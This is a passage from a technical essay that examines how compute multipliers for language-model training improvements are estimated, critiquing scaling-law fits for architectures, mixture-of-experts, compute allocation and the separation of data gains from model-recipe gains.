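The errors look larger when converted to tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter transformer, the law predicted a loss of about 2.05 and the real model reached 2.02, a difference of 0.034 nats. Under the law, the whole data penalty at that point is only about 0.16 nats, so closing that gap by adding text would take about three times as many tokens. Working back from the real loss to the predicted one gives a factor of about 2.5. An error of 1.69% in loss is therefore roughly a 2.7-fold error in tokens, which is larger than any multiplier in the hybrid's table.

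Some of this error would cancel in a ratio. If both laws overpredicted the loss by the same amount, the multiplier would change much less than either token count. But there is no 32-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid to test this, and at 7 billion parameters the errors didn't cancel. The transformer's real loss was about 0.006 nats higher than predicted, and the hybrid's was about 0.006 nats lower. Each error is equivalent to a difference of about 20% in tokens. Together they made the predicted gap between the models about 0.02 nats, when the real gap was about 0.03. These errors may not come entirely from the laws, because the ladder's learning-rate schedule differed from that of the full runs, and Olmo 3 7B also used an older data mix.

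### When the slopes are almost equal: JTok-M

A simpler method fits a straight line to each architecture's losses on logarithmic axes and assumes that the lines are parallel. The horizontal distance between them is then constant, so one multiplier applies at every budget. In *JTok*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method to claim that their design, JTok-M, needs 35% less compute than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

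JTok-M gives every layer extra tables that store vectors for each token in the vocabulary. A router chooses some of the current token's vectors, and the layer adds their weighted average to its output. The model only looks up these vectors, so it can have many more parameters for nearly the same FLOP. In this experiment, the tables had 50 times as many parameters as the rest of the model used on each token.

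At each of five budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary models of several sizes and found the best size. They then added JTok-M to that model and trained it with the same settings. JTok-M lowered the loss by 2.1% to 2.4% at every budget. The fitted lines were:

ordinary model: log₂ L = −0.2016 × log₁₀ C + 5.1334

JTok-M: log₂ L = −0.2009 × log₁₀ C + 5.0881

If the slopes are equal, the base-10 logarithm of the multiplier is the difference between the intercepts divided by the slope. The intercepts differ by 0.0453, which gives a saving of 40%. Yang and colleagues get 35% because they use a difference of 0.038, which doesn't match their published intercepts. Using each line's own slope gives about 30%.

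| Calculation | Compute saved | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Published intercepts, slopes treated as equal | 40% | 1.68 |
| Yang and colleagues' calculation | 35% | 1.54 |
| Published lines, each with its own slope | 30% | 1.44 |
| Interpolation between the measured losses | 28% to 34% | 1.39 to 1.50 |

Such a small difference in slope matters because the intercept is the predicted value at a budget of 1 FLOP, about 19 powers of ten below the real runs. Over that range, a slope difference of 0.0007 changes the gap between the lines by about 0.014, almost a third of the difference between the intercepts. The lines are therefore closer together at the real budgets than at the intercepts.

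If there is good reason to think the slopes are equal, it is better to fit both lines with one shared slope. Fitting the five published pairs of losses this way gives a saving of 31%. The evidence therefore favors a multiplier of about 1.45 over the claimed 1.54. The multiplier could be slightly higher if JTok-M were tested at its own best model size. However, JTok-M reduced training speed by 7% in the model that Yang and colleagues timed, which would lower a multiplier of 1.45 to about 1.35 when measured in training time.

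### Choosing the floor

The irreducible loss is often the hardest constant to estimate, because it describes a model with unlimited training, while all the data come from models with very little training. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Stanford, fits a separate irreducible loss for each architecture. When the researchers increased model size and training text together, the fitted value was 0.58 nats for their hybrid, SambaY, and 0.64 for a transformer. They take SambaY's lower value as the main evidence that it would do better at very large scale.

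A second experiment makes this hard to accept. With the model size fixed at 1 billion parameters, the transformer's fitted floor was 1.82, nearly the same as the hybrids'. Part of the increase from 0.64 is expected, because more training doesn't remove the loss penalty for a model's limited size. But with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, that penalty is only about 0.35 nats. Most of the remaining 0.8 is probably there because the runs determine the floor poorly, even though every curve explains at least 99.9% of the variation. If so, a difference of 0.06 between two architectures means very little.

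Scaling laws for different architectures can be fitted with one shared loss floor. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) tests several ways of passing information between layers, in models with 70 to 626 million parameters. It fits a shared floor of 2.101 to six designs and gives each its own coefficient and exponent. At a loss of 3.00, the baseline needs 1.30 times as many FLOP as one of the new designs.

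The shared floor still has to be right, because the other fitted constants depend on it. When *Complex KDA* (2026), a study of recurrent layers, replaced its fitted floors with a lower one from another study, its fitted exponent for data also fell. The paper warns that larger experiments could still change its constants noticeably.

Comparing predicted losses or budgets is therefore safer than comparing individual constants. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), which studies models that reuse the same layers several times, found that its runs only loosely determined A and B. It treats the lowest loss at each compute budget as comparable between architectures, but not the fitted exponents.

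Researchers can also fit a curve only to the baseline. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) takes the new model's measured loss at each of four sizes, uses the baseline's curve to find the compute the baseline would need to reach that loss, and averages the four ratios between that compute and the new model's. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) also fits only the baseline and reports compute multipliers of 1.3, 1.8 and 1.7 at 100 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Its fitted law has no floor on loss, and the largest new model reached a lower loss than every baseline run, so the 1.7 figure requires extrapolation. Extrapolating without a floor tends to underestimate the compute the baseline would need, which makes the multiplier too low.

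The most cautious method is to interpolate between measured losses and report nothing outside their range. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) does this and finds a compute multiplier of about 1.34 near 10²⁰ FLOP for one of its designs. The result doesn't show what the multiplier would be at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it doesn't depend on an estimated loss floor.

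### Ladders at large AI companies

Companies use the same method to plan their largest runs. Microsoft AI trained a ladder of mixture-of-experts models before MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Universal scaling law* (2026), the company's fitted law was

L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^(−0.177)

*Universal scaling law* also tests a new way to predict a model's whole loss curve, using the ladder and three checkpoints from the first 23% of MAI-Base-2's own training. The forecast extrapolates about 130-fold in compute and comes within 0.3% of the final loss. Under Microsoft AI's law, a 0.3% loss error at 10²⁵ FLOP would correspond to a compute error of about 12%. This is much smaller than the 2.7-fold error for Olmo 3 32B, though the early checkpoints probably helped. Estimating a multiplier would also require a similarly accurate curve for the other architecture, and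 few developers would pay for a very large run of a design they don't intend to use.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares a hybrid that has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, with a model that uses full attention in every layer. Both had the same training recipe, and the hybrid did better on every task evaluated. Moonshot later used the same kind of recurrent layer in a larger model, Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports the company's claim that K3's training is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That figure also reflects other architectural changes and better training and data recipes, so it isn't a multiplier for the architecture alone.

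## Savings that change with the size of the training run

A multiplier measured in small training runs applies to large ones only if both architectures improve at the same rate as compute grows. If the new one improves faster, small runs understate its savings in large ones. This seems to be true of the transformer. At a loss that small models can reach, it needs about an eighth of the compute of the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. Extrapolated to the compute typical of training runs in 2023, the multiplier is in the hundreds or the thousands, depending on whether the LSTM or the transformer is given that much compute.

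### Parallel and non-parallel curves

On a logarithmic plot of excess loss against compute, two architectures with the same scaling exponent have parallel lines. The horizontal distance between the lines represents the multiplier, so the multiplier is the same at every compute budget. If the exponents differ, the lines converge or diverge, and the multiplier changes with the budget.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single number with a compute-equivalent gain function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C). For two power laws with the same floor,

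f(C) = (K_old/K_new)^(1/a_new) × C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is constant. The function f is undefined where the old method's loss levels off before reaching the new method's, because no amount of compute would let the old method reach that loss.

C in this formula is the old method's budget. Researchers can also start from the new method's budget and calculate how much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. Both calculations give the same multiplier when the lines are parallel, but the second gives a larger one when the lines spread apart, because it compares the methods at a lower loss, where the gap is wider.

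*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same distinction for benchmark scores. Its main estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that better methods shift the line relating capability to compute without changing its slope. The paper leaves testing that assumption to future work.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) had already found evidence that slopes differ in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, for which they trained over 100 models of ten architectures. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). It used roughly 10% more computation at both sizes. The loss of Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation, fell by only about 3% between the base and large sizes, while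 the standard transformer's fell by about 8%. The standard transformer improved fastest with compute, although other designs beat it at some sizes. However, all the models trained for the same number of steps regardless of size, so these comparisons aren't compute-optimal.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers in 2020 on passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but did worse on later ones. At least part of the transformer's advantage therefore comes from making better use of earlier text.

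Gundlach and colleagues measured how the advantage changes with compute. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. For each architecture they took the lowest losses reached at budgets of 10¹⁶ FLOP and above, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093

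LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

At an excess loss of 3.4 nats, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At the harder target of 2.5 nats, it needed 29 times as much. The second figure probably involves some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the fitted line reaches an excess loss of 2.5 nats only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The same two formulas give multipliers for larger budgets, including the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. An LSTM trained with that budget has an excess loss of about 1.31 nats. The transformer reaches the same loss with 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the multiplier is about 365. A transformer trained with the full budget has an excess loss of about 0.76 nats. The LSTM would need 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so the multiplier is about 3,600.

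| Budget in FLOP | Multiplier if the LSTM gets the budget | Multiplier if the transformer gets the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 94 | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 | 3,600 |

These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. Rounding in the exponents alone means that one of the two multipliers in the last row could be from about 220 to 610, and the other from about 1,600 to 8,200. At the two losses that Gundlach and colleagues report, the rounded coefficients give multipliers of 6.8 and 25 instead of 7.9 and 29.

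Extrapolation adds much more uncertainty. The LSTM's line extends about five orders of magnitude beyond its largest run in the first case and more than eight in the second. Gundlach and colleagues tested their results with the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. The same test on the figure of 3,600, with the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, gives a range from about 500 to 39,000. Changing the assumed floor has much less effect on the figure.

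The confidence intervals for the exponents are at most ±0.001, but they don't cover errors in the experiment. As described earlier, better settings might improve the LSTM, while the short sequences probably favour it. It also seems that many of the losses were measured partway through training, before the learning rate had finished decaying. This affects both architectures, though not necessarily equally.

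Estimates for the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared, are closer together. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a multiplier of about 77, and they report that *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes a gain of about 60 times to the same change. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate a multiplier of 20 to 50 from the first transformer's results in machine translation. For example, the base transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as an earlier system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Translation is a different task with different baselines, so this estimate gives only rough support to the other two.

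Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether architecture changes the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite several that found little difference between architectures, and one on speech in which transformers improved faster than LSTMs. Their experiment is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows across the small budgets they tested, but the multiplier at 2023 budgets is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

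### From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's

A better split of compute between parameters and tokens can also produce a gain that grows with scale, even with the same architecture. Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size as compute to the power 0.73 and tokens as compute to the power 0.27. (Their exponent of 0.88, given earlier, is for a fixed batch size, while 0.73 assumes that the batch size is adjusted too.) The Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues instead implies increasing both at about the same rate.

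Gundlach and colleagues calculate what the change is worth by assuming that the Chinchilla law is correct. They find the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's allocation with compute C, and then the compute that the best allocation would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives these multipliers:

| Budget under Kaplan's allocation, in FLOP | Multiplier from switching to the best allocation |
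|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

Choosing model size by the Chinchilla law instead of Kaplan's rule gains almost nothing near 10¹⁹ FLOP, where both recommend a model with roughly 250 million parameters. Kaplan's rule recommends too small a model for training runs below that size, and too large a model trained on too little text for runs above it. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer following Kaplan's rule would train a 50-billion-parameter model on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law recommends about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

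The gain grows because Kaplan's allocation moves further from the best one, while the law's constants, including its exponents α and β, stay the same. Under Kaplan's rule, the number of tokens grows so slowly that the penalty for limited data falls only as C^(−0.076). With the best allocation, the data and size penalties both fall as C^(−0.154). The extra parameters in Kaplan's allocation reduce the size penalty faster, but that helps less and less once most of the remaining excess loss comes from too little data. The loss curve for Kaplan's allocation therefore bends on logarithmic axes, and no single exponent describes it.

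The ratio here also depends on which developer's budget is fixed. If the developer using the best allocation has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, one following Kaplan's rule would need about 7 times as much to match the loss, rather than 3.7 times.

The real gain was probably smaller for many models, because developers didn't necessarily follow Kaplan's rule. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Under Kaplan's rule, the same compute would have trained a model with about 720 billion parameters on about 115 billion tokens. By Gundlach and colleagues' method, the gain from switching to the best allocation would have been a factor of about 13 if Gopher had followed the rule, but it was only about 4 for the actual model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which allocation many developers used.

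### Mixture-of-experts models

Estimates of the saving from mixture-of-experts models range from a constant factor of 2 to a factor of more than 40 at very large compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues use 2, based on other researchers' comparisons rather than their own experiments. They note that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might give larger gains at larger budgets. Those methods fall outside the period they study, which ends in 2023.

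Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the saving directly. They trained over 300 models, choosing the learning rate and batch size from separate scaling laws for dense and mixture-of-experts models. In their experiments, which used up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the multiplier was higher at larger compute budgets and in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts on each token. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts on each token, their fitted formula predicts a multiplier of about 2.9 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 4.5 at 10²⁰ and more than 7 at 10²². The multiplier therefore grows by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

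One test of the prediction compared two models trained on the same trillion tokens: a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion, of which about 0.85 billion are active. The mixture-of-experts model reached a lower loss with about a seventh of the computation per token. This supports the prediction at one scale, but a single pair of models can't show how fast the saving grows. The mixture-of-experts model also needs nearly three times as much memory for its parameters, which a FLOP multiplier doesn't include.

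Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found a much larger saving. They split each expert into several smaller ones and sent each token to more of them, which keeps the number of active parameters the same but allows more combinations of experts. They chose the best expert size for each compute budget. Their scaling laws imply a multiplier of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising to more than 40 for budgets above 10²⁵ FLOP.

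The growth in that estimate is uncertain. Their largest mixture-of-experts runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP, so the figure of 40 requires extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Recalculating the multiplier from their rounded coefficients and predicted losses gives about 19 near 10²⁰ FLOP and only 28 near 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Source | Multiplier near 10²⁰ FLOP | Multiplier at larger budgets |
|---|---|---|
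| Gundlach and colleagues | 2 | 2, assumed constant |
| Tian and colleagues | about 4.5 | over 7 at 10²² FLOP |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 | over 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP |

The fraction of experts in use explains little of the gap between the last two estimates. Krajewski and colleagues' models used about 1.6% of their expert parameters on each token. In Tian and colleagues' formula, lowering the fraction from 3.1% to 1.6% raises the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP only from 4.5 to about 5.5. Differences in the data and in how well each team tuned its dense baseline may account for some of the rest.

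An earlier study by Clark and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the advantage shrinks as models grow and eventually disappears. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the study's fixed training length of 130 billion tokens. In their own fits, dense models gain more from extra parameters (an exponent of 0.126 against 0.115), while mixture-of-experts models gain more from extra text (0.147 against 0.127). Dense models therefore catch up if researchers increase only the model size, but mixture-of-experts models pull further ahead if the text increases as well. The same problem may affect Tay and colleagues' results, in which Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, improved more slowly with compute than the standard transformer. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled their largest Switch model badly.

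Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the two later studies to argue that a constant factor of 2 is too low. That seems right for well-designed models at large budgets, though the two studies disagree too much to support a specific replacement. The theory is also unsettled. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents, so the multiplier would stay roughly the same as compute grows.

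### Improvements that look constant

Many smaller changes to the transformer seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. Two examples are changes to normalization, which keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range, and to position encodings, which mark each token's position in the text. Gundlach and colleagues measured both in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Normalizing before each layer's calculation instead of after it had a multiplier of 1.87. Rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens by rotating their queries and keys, had a multiplier of 1.44 over the method used in the first transformers.

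Gundlach and colleagues tested whether such gains change with scale by comparing the modern transformer with an older version that reversed improvements to normalization, position encoding, the activation function (a simple operation inside the feed-forward network) and the learning-rate schedule. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the older one, and they treat these as practically equal.

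That is reasonable at the budgets they tested, but between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, even this small difference would increase the combined multiplier by a factor of about 1.8. The transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows about 50-fold over the same range. Testing the four changes together could also hide a gain that grows with scale if another gain shrinks.

Sanderson and colleagues tested individual changes at two sizes. They trained small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps and applied the direct method described earlier, using the unmodified model's final loss as the target.

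| Change | Multiplier at about 50 million parameters | Multiplier at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper calls the first two changes "compute-independent" because both help at either size, but the measured gains shrink at the larger size, so these results don't show that the multipliers are constant. It calls the last two "compute-dependent". These are multi-query attention, which shares keys and values between attention heads to save memory, and sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens. Both increased the compute needed at the smaller size and left it almost unchanged at the larger one.

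The results for the larger model are hard to interpret because the reported multipliers don't match the reported losses. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the unmodified model's 3.542. By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, its multiplier should therefore be at least 1, not 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, with a loss of 3.535.

The two sizes are also too close together to establish a trend, since the larger model used only about twice as much compute. The researchers classified mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent without testing them. Josephson, one of the co-authors, acknowledges in a summary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), that the classification rests on small experiments and published research rather than tests at many scales.

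In these experiments, FlashAttention saved more time on the larger model. It cut training from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 minutes to 320 for the larger one, so the time multiplier rose from 1.28 to 1.51.

Other gains shrink with scale, as Muon's advantage over AdamW did in Wen and Hall's experiments, described earlier. A multiplier measured on one small model could therefore be too high or too low for a large one.

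### Why the largest gains may depend on scale

The savings from the best-known improvements may grow with scale partly because researchers were looking for methods that worked in ever larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests this explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' results. It argues that if compute stopped growing, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

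Small tests could also lead researchers to reject a design that would have worked well at scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than the baseline in small runs but better in large ones. A developer can look for such methods by training the new design and the baseline at several budgets and comparing their slopes, but a small difference in slope is hard to measure without a wide range of budgets.

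## Adding up separate improvements

Researchers can estimate how much language-model training has improved by measuring a multiplier for each new method and multiplying the results. If one change halves the compute needed and another cuts it to a third, together they should cut it to a sixth. The calculation is correct only if each change saves the same proportion of compute with or without the other. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption on four changes made to the transformer since 2017. The product of the separate multipliers was 3.55, but the multiplier for all four together was 1.33.

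One kind of multiplication always works, as long as the target loss stays the same:

multiplier of A and B together = multiplier of A × multiplier of B once A is in place

Errors arise when researchers measure an improvement's savings in one design and add them to the total for another. Two changes that make training more stable may overlap, because the first leaves little instability for the second to remove. Other changes suit only some architectures. Gundlach and colleagues note that the optimizer Adam saves compute for transformers, but most of the leading LSTMs used other optimizers.

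### Removing four changes at once

Gundlach and colleagues measured each multiplier by ablation, which means removing one part of a design and seeing how much worse it gets. They started with a modern transformer and swapped in one older component at a time. The largest multipliers were those described earlier, 1.87 for the position of the normalization step and 1.44 for rotary position encoding. A newer activation function had a multiplier of 1.17, a simpler form of normalization 1.09, and the cosine learning-rate schedule less than 1.05. They then swapped in all the older components at once.

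They explain the shortfall by comparing the transformer to a car. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Judging engine progress by that swap would therefore overestimate it. Likewise, putting an older component into a modern transformer measures both the benefit of the newer component and the harm from the mismatch. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the results similarly, treating the old and new transformers as two packages, each made of parts that work well together.

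The mismatch would have to be severe, though. Moving only the normalization step back to its old position multiplies the compute the transformer needs by 1.87, while restoring all the old components multiplies it by only 1.33. The other old components would therefore have to offset much of the extra compute that the old normalization position requires.

A second way of analysing the experiments makes the interaction look much weaker. The figure of 1.33 comes from scaling laws fitted across many model sizes, while the separate multipliers come from a single size. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues also give the combined multipliers from individual training curves:

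| Comparison | Product of separate multipliers | Combined, from fitted scaling laws | Combined, from training curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old transformer to modern transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

With training curves, the product for the transformer changes is too high by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7. Using training curves is probably fairer, although a single curve is noisier than a fit to many runs.

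The LSTM row adds little independent evidence. Its product of 21.7 is the same 3.55 multiplied by about 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the old transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues measured as a whole. The product is too high by about the same factor in both rows because the same four changes cause the error.

Sanderson and colleagues added changes to a baseline instead of removing them, and found that the combined multiplier was close to the product of the separate ones. For their smaller model, the product of the multipliers for layer normalization and rotary encoding was 3.44, and the measured multiplier for the combination was 3.48. For the larger model, the figures were 1.92 and 1.80. Both combinations also included FlashAttention, which does not change the FLOP count. The size of the interaction therefore seems to depend on both the changes and the experimental design.

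Multiplication also compounds any bias in the individual estimates. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a method usually reported much larger gains than later comparisons did. If ten published multipliers are each 20% too high, their product is about six times too high, even if the improvements don't interact.

### The total for 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues allow for the interaction when they estimate total progress between 2012 and 2023. Their current total is a multiplier of about 3,360 at the scale of 2023:

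| Change | Multiplier | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the four smaller changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, which counts halvings of the compute requirement. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress on that scale. The 2.6 multiplier is roughly the 1.33 from the joint ablation times the factor of 2 assumed for mixture-of-experts models. If Gundlach and colleagues had used 3.55 instead of 1.33, the total would have been about 9,000.

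The 352 and the 3.7 aren't separate measurements. In the experiments, both architectures were close to compute-optimal, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much worse the transformer would have done with Kaplan's allocation. The product of the two numbers is about 1,300, close to the 1,400 implied by the rounded scaling laws for the LSTM and the old transformer when the transformer gets the whole 2023 budget. The allocation factor therefore accounts for part of the extrapolated gap between the two architectures rather than adding to it, so if the extrapolation is wrong, most of the total is wrong too.

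In the sensitivity test described earlier, which changes the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed fixed. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the coefficient in the formula fixed instead, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that also changes the losses they had measured. The narrower range is more sensible, but 25% is a chosen test value, so the range isn't a confidence interval. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case.

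The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, which commentators still often cite. Both totals are below the 22,000 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for the same period. The difference is only weak evidence about missing improvements, since 22,000 is well within the range of the sensitivity test.

Readers of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed many improvements that the ablations didn't cover, including the Muon optimizer and attention designs that need less memory for long texts. A reply on the paper's behalf pointed out that it covers only the period up to mid-2023, so some of these improvements came too late to be included.

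### How the baseline changes the rate

A total improvement of 3,360 times over 11 years averages about 2.1 times a year. The same average could come from a steady stream of inventions or from one invention followed by years of growth in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same method, each trained with more compute than the last. The multiplier relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but relative to dense transformers the same models have a constant multiplier of 2, so the growth rate is 0%.

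The 63% follows from the difference in scaling exponents. Under the fitted laws, a transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the version of the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of leading models grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the multiplier would grow 60% to 75% a year without any new ideas.

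This creates another problem for adding up progress. Suppose a developer compares each year's methods with the previous year's and multiplies the results. In the example, every yearly multiplier is 1, so the product stays at 1, while a single comparison with the LSTM gives a multiplier that keeps growing. Both calculations are correct, but only the yearly one shows whether researchers have found anything better than what they already had.

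Using a recent baseline removes most of this distortion. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company that trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, a multiplier of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the multiplier is 2.5. The gap between 3.3 and 2.5 is small compared with the gap between 63% and 0% a year, because compute grows much less in a single year.

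### Crossing model recipes with datasets

Better training data also reduces the compute needed, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises both this gap and the long extrapolation, and suggests that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

The progress that architecture doesn't explain isn't a measure of data's contribution. In the comments on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a LessWrong post, one reader compared the older total of 6,930 with 22,000 and suggested that, on a naive reading, data had contributed at most a factor of 3. The reader doubted this because both figures are based on loss, and better data might mainly improve performance on practical tasks. A co-author of the Gundlach paper replied that the paper doesn't claim that data fills the gap.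 With the current total, the same comparison would give data a factor of 6.5, although nothing about the data has changed.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the machine-learning researcher Beren (2025) proposed a direct test, which is to train an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute each time. Beren expected the data to matter far more than the recipe. The Chinese model Qwen3, Beren pointed out, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but does much better. Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering text, while Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Beren offered the prediction as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence.

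Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule as well as architecture. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

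They trained combinations of recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. A compute-optimal model of that size has roughly 250 million parameters and trains on 7 billion tokens. Loss wouldn't give a fair comparison because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. Patel and Han therefore used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had a compute multiplier of 12.0, and the improvement in model recipes had one of 3.7. (This 3.7 has no connection with the 3.7 for Chinchilla's allocation.)

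### Why 12.0 and 3.7 don't make 44

If the two gains were independent, their product would be about 44. Patel and Han also estimated yearly rates, which imply a much smaller total:

| Improvement | Multiplier per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51 | 12 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both, as measured together | 1.57 | 15 |

Yet Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent. Their evidence is a linear model that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset. The model explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

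That is consistent with a large interaction. The multiplier is 1 with no improvement, 12.0 with better data only, 3.7 with a better recipe only, and 15 with both. A model that adds the logarithms of the two gains explains about 94% of the variation among these four cases, even though it would be exactly right only if the last multiplier were 44. The additive model fits well because the separate effects of data and recipe are so large, but it misses much of the effect of combining them. The remaining 12% of the variation in Patel and Han's scores also includes noise, because each combination in the grid had only one training run.

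Score gains can also add up even when the compute multipliers don't multiply. A weak model does little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, and extra compute may barely raise its score at first, so gaining one point takes a lot of compute. Once scores start rising faster, each point takes less. The combined improvement may reach this steeper part of the curve, and its compute multiplier would then be smaller than the product of the separate ones. For this to explain a multiplier of 15 instead of 44, the curve would have to be about 40% steeper on average over the combined gain than over the separate gains. That is plausible, but the benchmark results are noisy, and the data and recipe improvements may also overlap.

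Whatever the cause, the interaction makes it impossible to give data and models unique shares of the total. If 12.0 and 3.7 are both measured from the 2019 starting point, the split depends on which improvement comes first:

| Order | Data multiplier | Model multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Model recipe first | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Average of the two on a logarithmic scale | 7.0 | 2.1 |

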